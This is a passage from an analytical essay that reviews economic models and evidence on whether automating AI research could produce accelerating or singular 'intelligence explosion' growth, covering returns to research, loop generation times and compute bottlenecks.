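With the stock of chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency now adds AI researchers, which raises efficiency's growth rate by a factor of 2^λ, but also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research, λ/β, is greater than 1.

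Authors use the letter r for both quantities, so their figures are easy to misread. In Ord's paper, r is the exponent 1+λ−β, while others use r for the return to research. Both equal 1 at the same point, so a value above 1 means that progress accelerates under either definition, but the same value can imply different rates of acceleration. With an exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If λ is 0.5, a return to research of 1.2 gives an exponent of only 1.08, and each doubling takes about 6 per cent less time.

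The return to research is useful because researchers can try to estimate it from past data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method, which compares the growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research inputs behind it. If quality has grown faster, the return is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that the return is probably above 1, though estimates vary a good deal.

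This model covers only cheaper AI labour. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and many kinds of work can't be marked this way.

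### Ten doublings at three different rates

Suppose a company has just automated its research, its stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The table shows how long later doublings take if λ is slightly greater than, equal to, or slightly less than β.

| | λ − β = +0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doublings (32 times) | 26 months | 30 months | 35 months |
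| Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| Twenty doublings (about a million times) | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |
| Infinity | about 90 months | never | never |

If λ is 0.5, these columns correspond to returns to research of 1.25, 1 and 0.83. An outside observer would struggle to tell the three cases apart during the first two years. By the twentieth doubling, the slowest case has taken almost four times as long as the fastest.

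The initial speed can matter more than which side of the line the company is on. If efficiency used to double once a year, and automation speeds up research so that the first doubling takes only one month, the times in the table shrink to a sixth of their length. Ten years' worth of progress then takes about seven and a half, ten or fourteen months in the three cases. GovAI would call each of these an intelligence explosion, although only the first is self-sustaining acceleration.

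Growth in the number of chips also makes a large difference. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.6 and compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ ÷ (β − λ) = 5 times as fast as compute. With compute doubling every seven months, efficiency would eventually double about every six weeks, though it would take several years to get close to that pace. Progress would slow down if deliveries of new chips stopped. The calculation assumes that research needs nothing except researchers.

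The size of an explosion is a separate question from its speed. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out, so progress has no ceiling. If the best possible software were only 32 times as efficient as today's, the fastest case in the table would end after 26 months, long before the equation reaches infinity. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate both size and speed with a simulation. According to Ord, they modelled a mix of human and AI labour in which AI's share rose as it became more efficient. Acceleration therefore builds up gradually, whereas the table assumes that automation is complete on the first day.

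The table also assumes that there is no minimum time for a doubling. Suppose instead that each doubling is one turn of the loop, in which a company designs, trains and tests a new model, and that each turn takes at least four months. In the fastest case, the first six doublings take 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9, 4.5 and 4.2 months. The seventh would take just under four without the limit, so from then on every doubling takes exactly four months and growth is exponential. The limit removes the singularity, but efficiency still doubles twenty times, a gain of about a millionfold, by month 90, when it would otherwise have reached infinity.

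### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation with A^r, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

In this equation the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, which is roughly the number of digits in A. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. Because its number of zeros doubles every year, A grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite at every date.

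To find out whether growth is singular, one can add up the time that each small gain takes. If dA/dt = f(A), where f is any formula that stays above zero, the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

With A^r and r above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite. With A × log(A), the time for the nth doubling shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, so the total time has no limit. The company whose doublings took twelve, six, four and three months follows the second pattern.

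This kind of growth could arise if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they benefited slightly from one another's discoveries. Although the inventor Ray Kurzweil is closely associated with the word "singularity", he thought this form more plausible than one that reaches infinity. Ord considers it a narrow possibility as long as growth is smooth, because duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily slow it.

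Accelerating growth is hard to interpret because growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose an AI company's main measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will always stay finite. Someone who knew only the A^r equation would conclude from the same three months that it was heading for infinity.

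### Why the time for each loop matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. The sound gets louder in steps because it has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before it is amplified again. At a distance of 30 metres, each step would last about a tenth of a second, whereas a step in AI research can take months or years.

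Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 2 and time measured in months. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity after half a month. If each gain arrives only at the end of a month, A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after four months. When the generation time, the time for one turn of the loop, is fixed, no formula for the gains can make A infinite in a finite period, because the period contains a finite number of steps and each step adds a finite amount.

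Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the loops add up to more than any finite number.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. The gains don't have to grow, since adding 1 to A in every loop is enough if the loops shorten fast enough. Solomonoff's machines meet both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

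Ord illustrates the conditions with two extreme processes. In the first, the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on units of time, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second is singular, and if the unit is a month, it reaches infinity after about 100 months. But if both start from A = 1, A is 620 digits long in the first process shortly after two months, while in the second it has grown by only about 69 after fifty months. For people living through an explosion, its speed over the next few years therefore matters more than whether it is singular.

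Doubling time cannot be used in place of generation time, because it can fall towards zero while generation time stays fixed. This can happen if a company trains one model a year and each gain is much larger than the last. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten generation times indefinitely. Some loops are already short, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, which can take seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes AI capable, so these gains would probably run out soon unless the model itself improved. Better methods for a model's main training run take months to pay off, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop. AI might shorten each of these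 loops considerably and still leave it with some minimum length.

If so, he expects an explosion to pass through several phases:

1. Human researchers make all the improvements, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each loop, so the growth rate rises.
3. The loops can't get any shorter. Capability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

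The third phase depends on every loop improving capability by the same percentage. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the loops stopped getting shorter. The ceiling might also be well below the greatest possible intelligence. For example, today's kind of neural network could reach its limit, or developers could run out of data about skills that people can't easily put into words.

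These arguments weaken the case for singular growth much more than the case for rapid change. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation covers one way for AI to improve AI, by running more researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general method. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects, and label each arrow with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths together. If the total is greater than 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in human labour or compute.

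Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better methods produce more capable AI, which helps to find further methods. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the pace of discovery) > 1

Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. It also raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The total effect is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8 per cent. Discovery speeds up by a smaller percentage than efficiency rises, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5, the total becomes 1.12 per cent and the growth rate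 rises.

Jones's model with AI researchers is a special case where the direct effect is 1−β and the other loop contributes λ. Under the more general condition, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration, because the total can exceed 1 while a company still employs many human researchers and can stay below 1 after it has automated all its research.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into three factors that researchers might be able to measure: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of efficiency on capability. Their rough calculation relies heavily on AI companies' reports about the second factor.

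The elasticities can change as AI improves, so acceleration may not last. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each of which takes 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second part ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times more efficient reduces the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the second part raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

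A low ceiling has a similar effect. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast on that chip, however good the AI becomes.

Progress may also accelerate in only a narrow range of skills. An AI system might become excellent at making code run faster, where a computer can score every attempt, without getting much better at running a hospital. The loop requires only the skills that improve AI, so gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

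### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = (gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

An improvement leads to a larger one if R is above 1 and to a smaller one if R is below 1. In the AI version of Jones's model, ignoring delays, R is λ/β, the return to research. Burtsev adds the share of the gain that reaches the next system, because a company may fail to use much of what AI produces. If AI proposes a thousand good ideas but the staff can review only a hundred, most of the possible gain is lost.

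In the simplest version of this model, a company that hires more people or buys more chips makes faster progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be very fast with R below 1. It can also look ordinary for some time after R passes 1, because compounding is weak near the threshold. The speed of progress alone is therefore poor evidence about whether improvements are compounding.

The delay before an improvement feeds into a new system also limits how fast growth can compound. However many researchers and chips a company has, the effect of an extra improvement cannot compound faster than the natural logarithm of R divided by that delay. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least ten months to double. Halving the delay lowers that minimum to five months.

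R can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's examples, difficulty rises without limit as AI approaches the limit of the current approach. If R starts at 2.5 and the gain from better AI stays constant, the same difficulty curve lowers R to 1.25 halfway to that limit, 1 at 60 per cent of the way and 0.5 at 80 per cent. A new approach to AI could then move the limit and start the process again.

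Burtsev's model also applies to several companies at once. Suppose each improvement at either of two rival companies leads to 0.7 of an improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's research is self-amplifying on its own, but the industry has an R of 1.1. A regulator who looked at each company separately would miss the explosion they were producing together. The 0.4 depends on how much the companies learn from each other through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs.

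### Loops through money and chips

The models so far leave out the reinvestment of profits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds this loop through the wider economy, in which higher output pays for more research. It also allows research in one field to help research in others, as when better software leads to better chips. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

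Cunningham and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies and split the total into three parts, which must add up to more than 1. For example:

- The core loop, in which better AI finds better methods, contributes 0.8.
- Better AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data, which contributes 0.2.
- Better AI earns money that pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which contributes 0.12.

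These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone would fade. The income can be the whole economy's or a single company's. A company whose revenue rises can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects national output, and this is already happening.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. That small amount of automation in other sectors can be enough if the software loop is already close to the threshold of 1. If software contributed 0.97, the other loops would need to supply only a little more than 0.03. Bottlenecks did not overturn the result as long as AI took over tasks fast enough, which is a substantial condition. Six years is the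 time to infinite growth in a model, so it is better read as a sign of how strong the loops are than as a forecast.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. These figures are judgements based on qualitative reasons. One reason to rate chip production highest is that a second factory can be a copy of the first, so expansion depends less on new ideas.

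The loop they consider most likely to keep accelerating is therefore one of the slowest. Governments would probably see acceleration coming in construction sites and power stations if it needs the economic loops, but the first signs would be inside AI companies if software is enough.

### What the models cannot settle

Past data can fit two models that disagree completely about the future. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them:

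- Usual model: capability = A × T
- Alternative: capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose training compute, T, is 100 and efficiency, A, rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models, so nothing in this period would show which model is correct. Then AI takes over the research and raises A to 1,000 on the same chips. Capability reaches 100,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative until the company buys more compute.

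Ord makes the same point about acceleration. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule it out. Strong returns today make an explosion more likely, but they may weaken later, and weak returns could strengthen as AI becomes more capable.

Near the threshold, small errors in the estimated return to research greatly change the forecast. If the return is known only to lie between 0.83 and 1.25, every column of the table of doublings remains possible, and a millionfold gain could take from 67 months to almost 21 years. This range will be hard to narrow much because researchers disagree about how to measure both efficiency and research effort.

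Some measures of capability can also reach infinity without any extraordinary change in the system. For example, the average number of tasks an AI system does per mistake is 100 at 99 per cent reliability, 1,000 at 99.9 per cent, and infinite at perfect reliability. Ord warns that time horizons have a similar weakness. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

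Ord would like AI companies to measure their generation times and suggests that governments might require them to report these, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks that a computer can check. A company knows when it started and finished each model, so it could report these times without first settling how to measure intelligence. But they would not show whether research was getting harder faster than AI was getting better at it.

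## Does research get harder as it advances?

In most fields where economists have measured it, each further advance takes more research than the one before. This is the main empirical objection to an intelligence explosion. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new system will face a harder problem than its maker did, and the cycle of self-improvement may gradually slow.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected much of the evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). (One of them is the Charles Jones of the 1995 growth model.) They split growth into two parts:

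Growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10 per cent a year, and some years later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same 10 per cent, research productivity has halved. Paul Romer assumed no such decline in his original model of growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* explains that a constant number of researchers in that model produces a constant growth rate.

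According to an explanation published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective" number of researchers by dividing total spending on research and development by the wage of a scientist. A firm that spends $300 million a year when scientists earn $150,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 800 and spends the rest on equipment. Dividing by the wage avoids counting a rise in scientists' pay as a rise in research effort.

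Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but they found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, despite its title, calls this perhaps their most compelling evidence.

Thorstad cites similar results from other fields. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so research productivity roughly halved in twenty years. The United States has 23 times as many researchers as in 1930, but its economy grows no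 faster.

A shortage of ideas may not be the only cause of the decline. Drug companies now have to run larger and more careful trials, which raises the cost of each approval even if chemists find promising molecules as easily as before. Chip companies also research things other than density, such as energy use. Still, the same decline appears in so many fields that AI research would be unusual if it didn't show it too.

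### With and without a growing workforce

From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more research than the last, on average. If chip companies had kept the same number of researchers throughout, and each doubling had still needed 14 per cent more research than the one before, they would have managed about ten doublings by 2014. Chips would then have been about a thousand times as dense as in 1971, instead of a few million times.

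The steady trend therefore depended on a growing workforce, and it would be a mistake to expect the same progress from a fixed one. The same caution applies to AI, because companies have kept adding researchers and chips as AI has rapidly improved.

In an intelligence explosion, though, research produces more researchers. Chip research had to grow by only 14 per cent with each doubling of chip density to keep the pace steady. If it had doubled each time instead, the first doubling of density would have taken 24 months, the next about 14 and the one after that about 8. This did not happen, because people still did most of the work of designing chips.

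The chip data thus imply a return to research of about 5, since density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That is far above 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate if the gains went back into research. For the whole economy, the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse used has research effort growing by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent. That gives a return of only about 0.3, which is too low for progress to accelerate, and each doubling of technology takes about nine times as much research as the last.

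Thorstad considers whether AI systems that do research might escape this problem entirely. He grants that research productivity declines partly because people have to learn so much before they can contribute, which is much less of an obstacle for AI. But he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect AI research to become harder. It doesn't establish whether AI research will become harder at the rate seen in chip research or at the rate seen across the whole economy.

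### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) have tried to measure this for software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as finding that past returns were too low for progress to accelerate without an additional feedback loop. With a fixed number of human researchers, then, software has behaved like other fields. Eth and Davidson still concluded, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that automated research could supply a loop strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

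The return to research compares doublings of efficiency with doublings of research effort, and both are uncertain. The 700-fold fall in the computation needed to match GPT-2 averages out to a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a much faster rate, a tenfold yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model of a given ability.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five benchmarks. They found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The rate depended heavily on the age of the capability. The cost fell by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a capability was new and by 32 per cent a quarter (just under fivefold a year) after two years.

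Prices are also an imperfect measure of progress in algorithms, because they fall when chips get cheaper or when a second company starts selling something that only one could offer before. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may tune their models to popular benchmarks, although they don't think this can explain the whole decline in prices.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. If spending on chips has risen faster than the number of researchers, counting staff will give a lower growth rate than counting all spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Training runs aren't the same as research, but companies test new methods on similarly expensive chips.

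The table shows the return to research for different combinations of these growth rates, on the assumption that both stay steady.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort grows 1.5 times a year | Effort grows 2.5 times a year | Effort grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Using the same GPT-2 figure, a researcher who counted only staff might put the return above 2, while one who counted all spending might put it below 1. They could agree on every fact about the past and still disagree about whether an automated company would speed up.

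Other choices also affect the estimate. Better methods can make an AI system more capable as well as cheaper to run, so a calculation that counts only the lower running costs will understate how much research the improvement makes possible. But some methods may work well only in very large models. Part of their benefit then comes from compute, and crediting the whole benefit to research overstates the return.

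Duplicated work could also lower the return, because an AI company could multiply its workforce much faster than the workforce in past data, which grew over years. The roughly even odds that Forethought gave to a self-sustaining software loop seem reasonable, and the available data could hardly support a much more confident figure in either direction.

### What the next step costs

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, progress accelerates without additional staff or compute if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. The estimate is based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers.

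A gain of 9 per cent per point multiplies research productivity by about 2.4 over ten points, but the loop needs a multiple of about 4 to sustain itself. It is therefore too weak, though not by a wide margin. Naam estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The size of the shortfall matters because the loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has risen recently, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If Naam is right, the loop would have to strengthen much more before that could happen.

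The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published another estimate in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith takes this as evidence against an explosion.

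Ideas are getting harder to find, which is some evidence against an intelligence explosion, since one would be much easier otherwise. But ideas also got harder to find in the chip industry, where the return to research was about 5, so this trend alone doesn't show that the self-improvement loop would fade.

### Easy ideas that people have missed

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. Some ideas that people found hard, or never thought of, may be easy for AI. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics. AI has found many mathematical results within reach of existing methods because it is very persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

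Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a similar prediction. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After the company upgraded one of them, that model began answering long-standing questions one after another in a single chat thread. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks the same could happen in deep learning research, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks many advances in pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027".

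AI could find many ideas that people had missed, as a finer net would catch more of the fish in Thorstad's pond, but the pond would still empty. The missed ideas would therefore produce a burst of progress without changing the long-run return to research. How long the burst lasted would depend on how many missed ideas there are, which nobody knows.

The two fields also differ in how easily results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof with fairly little computation, whereas a new training method may work in small experiments and fail in a large model, so finding the idea is only part of the work. Even so, several years' worth of advances within months would be an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense, and estimates based on past human research could easily miss it.

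### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Whether returns diminish can also depend on how someone measures progress. The chess ratings that Thorstad cites come from a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues also examined Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of transistors in the best chips grew that much.

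The result for chess and Go depends on the Elo scale being logarithmic. If every tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points, for example, each increase also multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 3.2.

Weather prediction is similar if progress means forecasting further ahead. Small errors in the starting data grow roughly exponentially as the forecast runs. Each extra day of forecast may therefore require cutting those errors by the same factor, so adding days at a steady rate would require exponential gains in precision. A farmer cares about the number of days, while an engineer who builds weather instruments might care more about precision.

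Thorstad invites anyone who objects to these measures to propose one that shows exponential growth in intelligence. Odds of winning would technically qualify. Using them would remove his evidence that intelligence grows slowly, but it wouldn't provide evidence of fast growth, because a chess program with a million times better odds against a grandmaster is not a million times better at designing chess programs.

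OpenAI's recent *Perplexity and Intelligence* illustrates the problem with current models. In it, Pachocki proposed judging progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower scores are better. On the company's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while its newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next fragment rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to at least 45.

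The gains are numerically small, but Pachocki associates the first score with fluent conversation, the second with useful step-by-step reasoning, and scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

Log-perplexity can also miss progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in log-perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining. Someone who looked only at log-perplexity in late 2025 would have concluded that AI research had become extremely hard.

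Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the log-perplexity curve comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that the return to research is above 1, because effort rose too. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

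The choice of scale for measuring intelligence does not affect whether each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. If Epoch AI redefined the ECI so that every old point became two new ones, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate would fall from 15 per cent per point to about 7.2 per cent, and their estimate of the actual gain would fall from 9 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. The loop would still be too weak, by the same proportion. The question of whether "intelligence" grows exponentially, however, has no answer until someone chooses a scale.

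### A million years of accelerating growth

The longest record of growth is more favourable to an explosion than the research data since 1930. Ord describes Michael Kremer's model of why world population growth sped up over the last million years. In the model, more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. This loop produces hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. The loop for AI is the same, with copies of software in place of children.

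David Roodman's 2020 model of explosive growth, as Thorstad acknowledges, also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Even a return of 0.3, like the one for the modern economy, could have allowed growth to accelerate in a farming society near subsistence. Each extra person in such a society lowers everyone's income only a little, so a doubling of technology could support many more than twice as many people, which would have made the loop stronger than the return alone suggests. Something similar could happen with AI if better methods made each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper.

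The historical argument relies on rough estimates of early population, because nobody counted the world's population in prehistory. Growth that looks like a smooth curve may also have come in a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and later of industry, each with its own causes. Two or three jumps would be much weaker evidence of a general law than a million years of steady acceleration.

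The pattern also failed to predict later population growth. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He takes the failed forecast as a warning against assuming that rapid growth will last.

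Proponents can reply that AI could restore the feedback loop between better technology and more researchers. The loop broke because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer brought a proportionate increase in the number of researchers. An AI company can use extra income to run more AI researchers without waiting for anyone to be born or educated, provided it can get the chips.

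This is a good explanation of why acceleration might return after a long pause, but it also shows how a loop can fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of research. Someone in 1960 with a perfect estimate of how quickly ideas were getting harder to find could not have predicted from it that families were about to become smaller.

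## Could compute, data or waiting time stop the loop?

A company that automates its research gains workers, but research also uses chips, data and time. If one of these runs short, the loop can stall even though plenty of good ideas remain.

### A million researchers and a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. It replaces the researchers with a million AI systems that are just as good and run on other chips. Ten systems now share each experimental chip, so each system gets 2.4 hours on it a day.

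How much more research the company does depends on whether researchers and chips are complements or substitutes. More of one complement is little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Substitutes can replace each other, as trains and planes can between two cities. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

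Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula. If both have equal weight, it is

Research effort = (½ × K^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s)

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its starting level. The exponent s is 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how far research effort rises above its starting level if the number of chips stays the same.

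| Elasticity of substitution | A million AI researchers | Ten million AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 2,550 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers could at most double the original effort, however many were added. At an elasticity of 2, ten times as many researchers do almost ten times as much.

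Whitfill and Wu show that a return to research above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if labour and compute are substitutes, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two have equal weights, the return has to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next so much easier that a human team of fixed size would speed up too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

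### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute easily replaces labour, the companies should have shifted their spending towards compute.

In the first version of the estimate, the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more compute per employee. With that elasticity, the million AI researchers in the example would produce about 330 times the original research effort.

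The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. It replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which gives an elasticity of −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

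The answers differ because a unit of computation became cheaper, while a full-size experiment became more expensive as the largest models grew quickly. In the first version, companies bought more computation as its price fell. In the second, they kept paying for experiments even though the price was rising faster than wages, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and labour complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. The data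 also include only 27 observations, all from companies whose staff grew over years, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold jump in labour.

A direct test would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more labour and others more experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

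### How far companies could stretch their experiments

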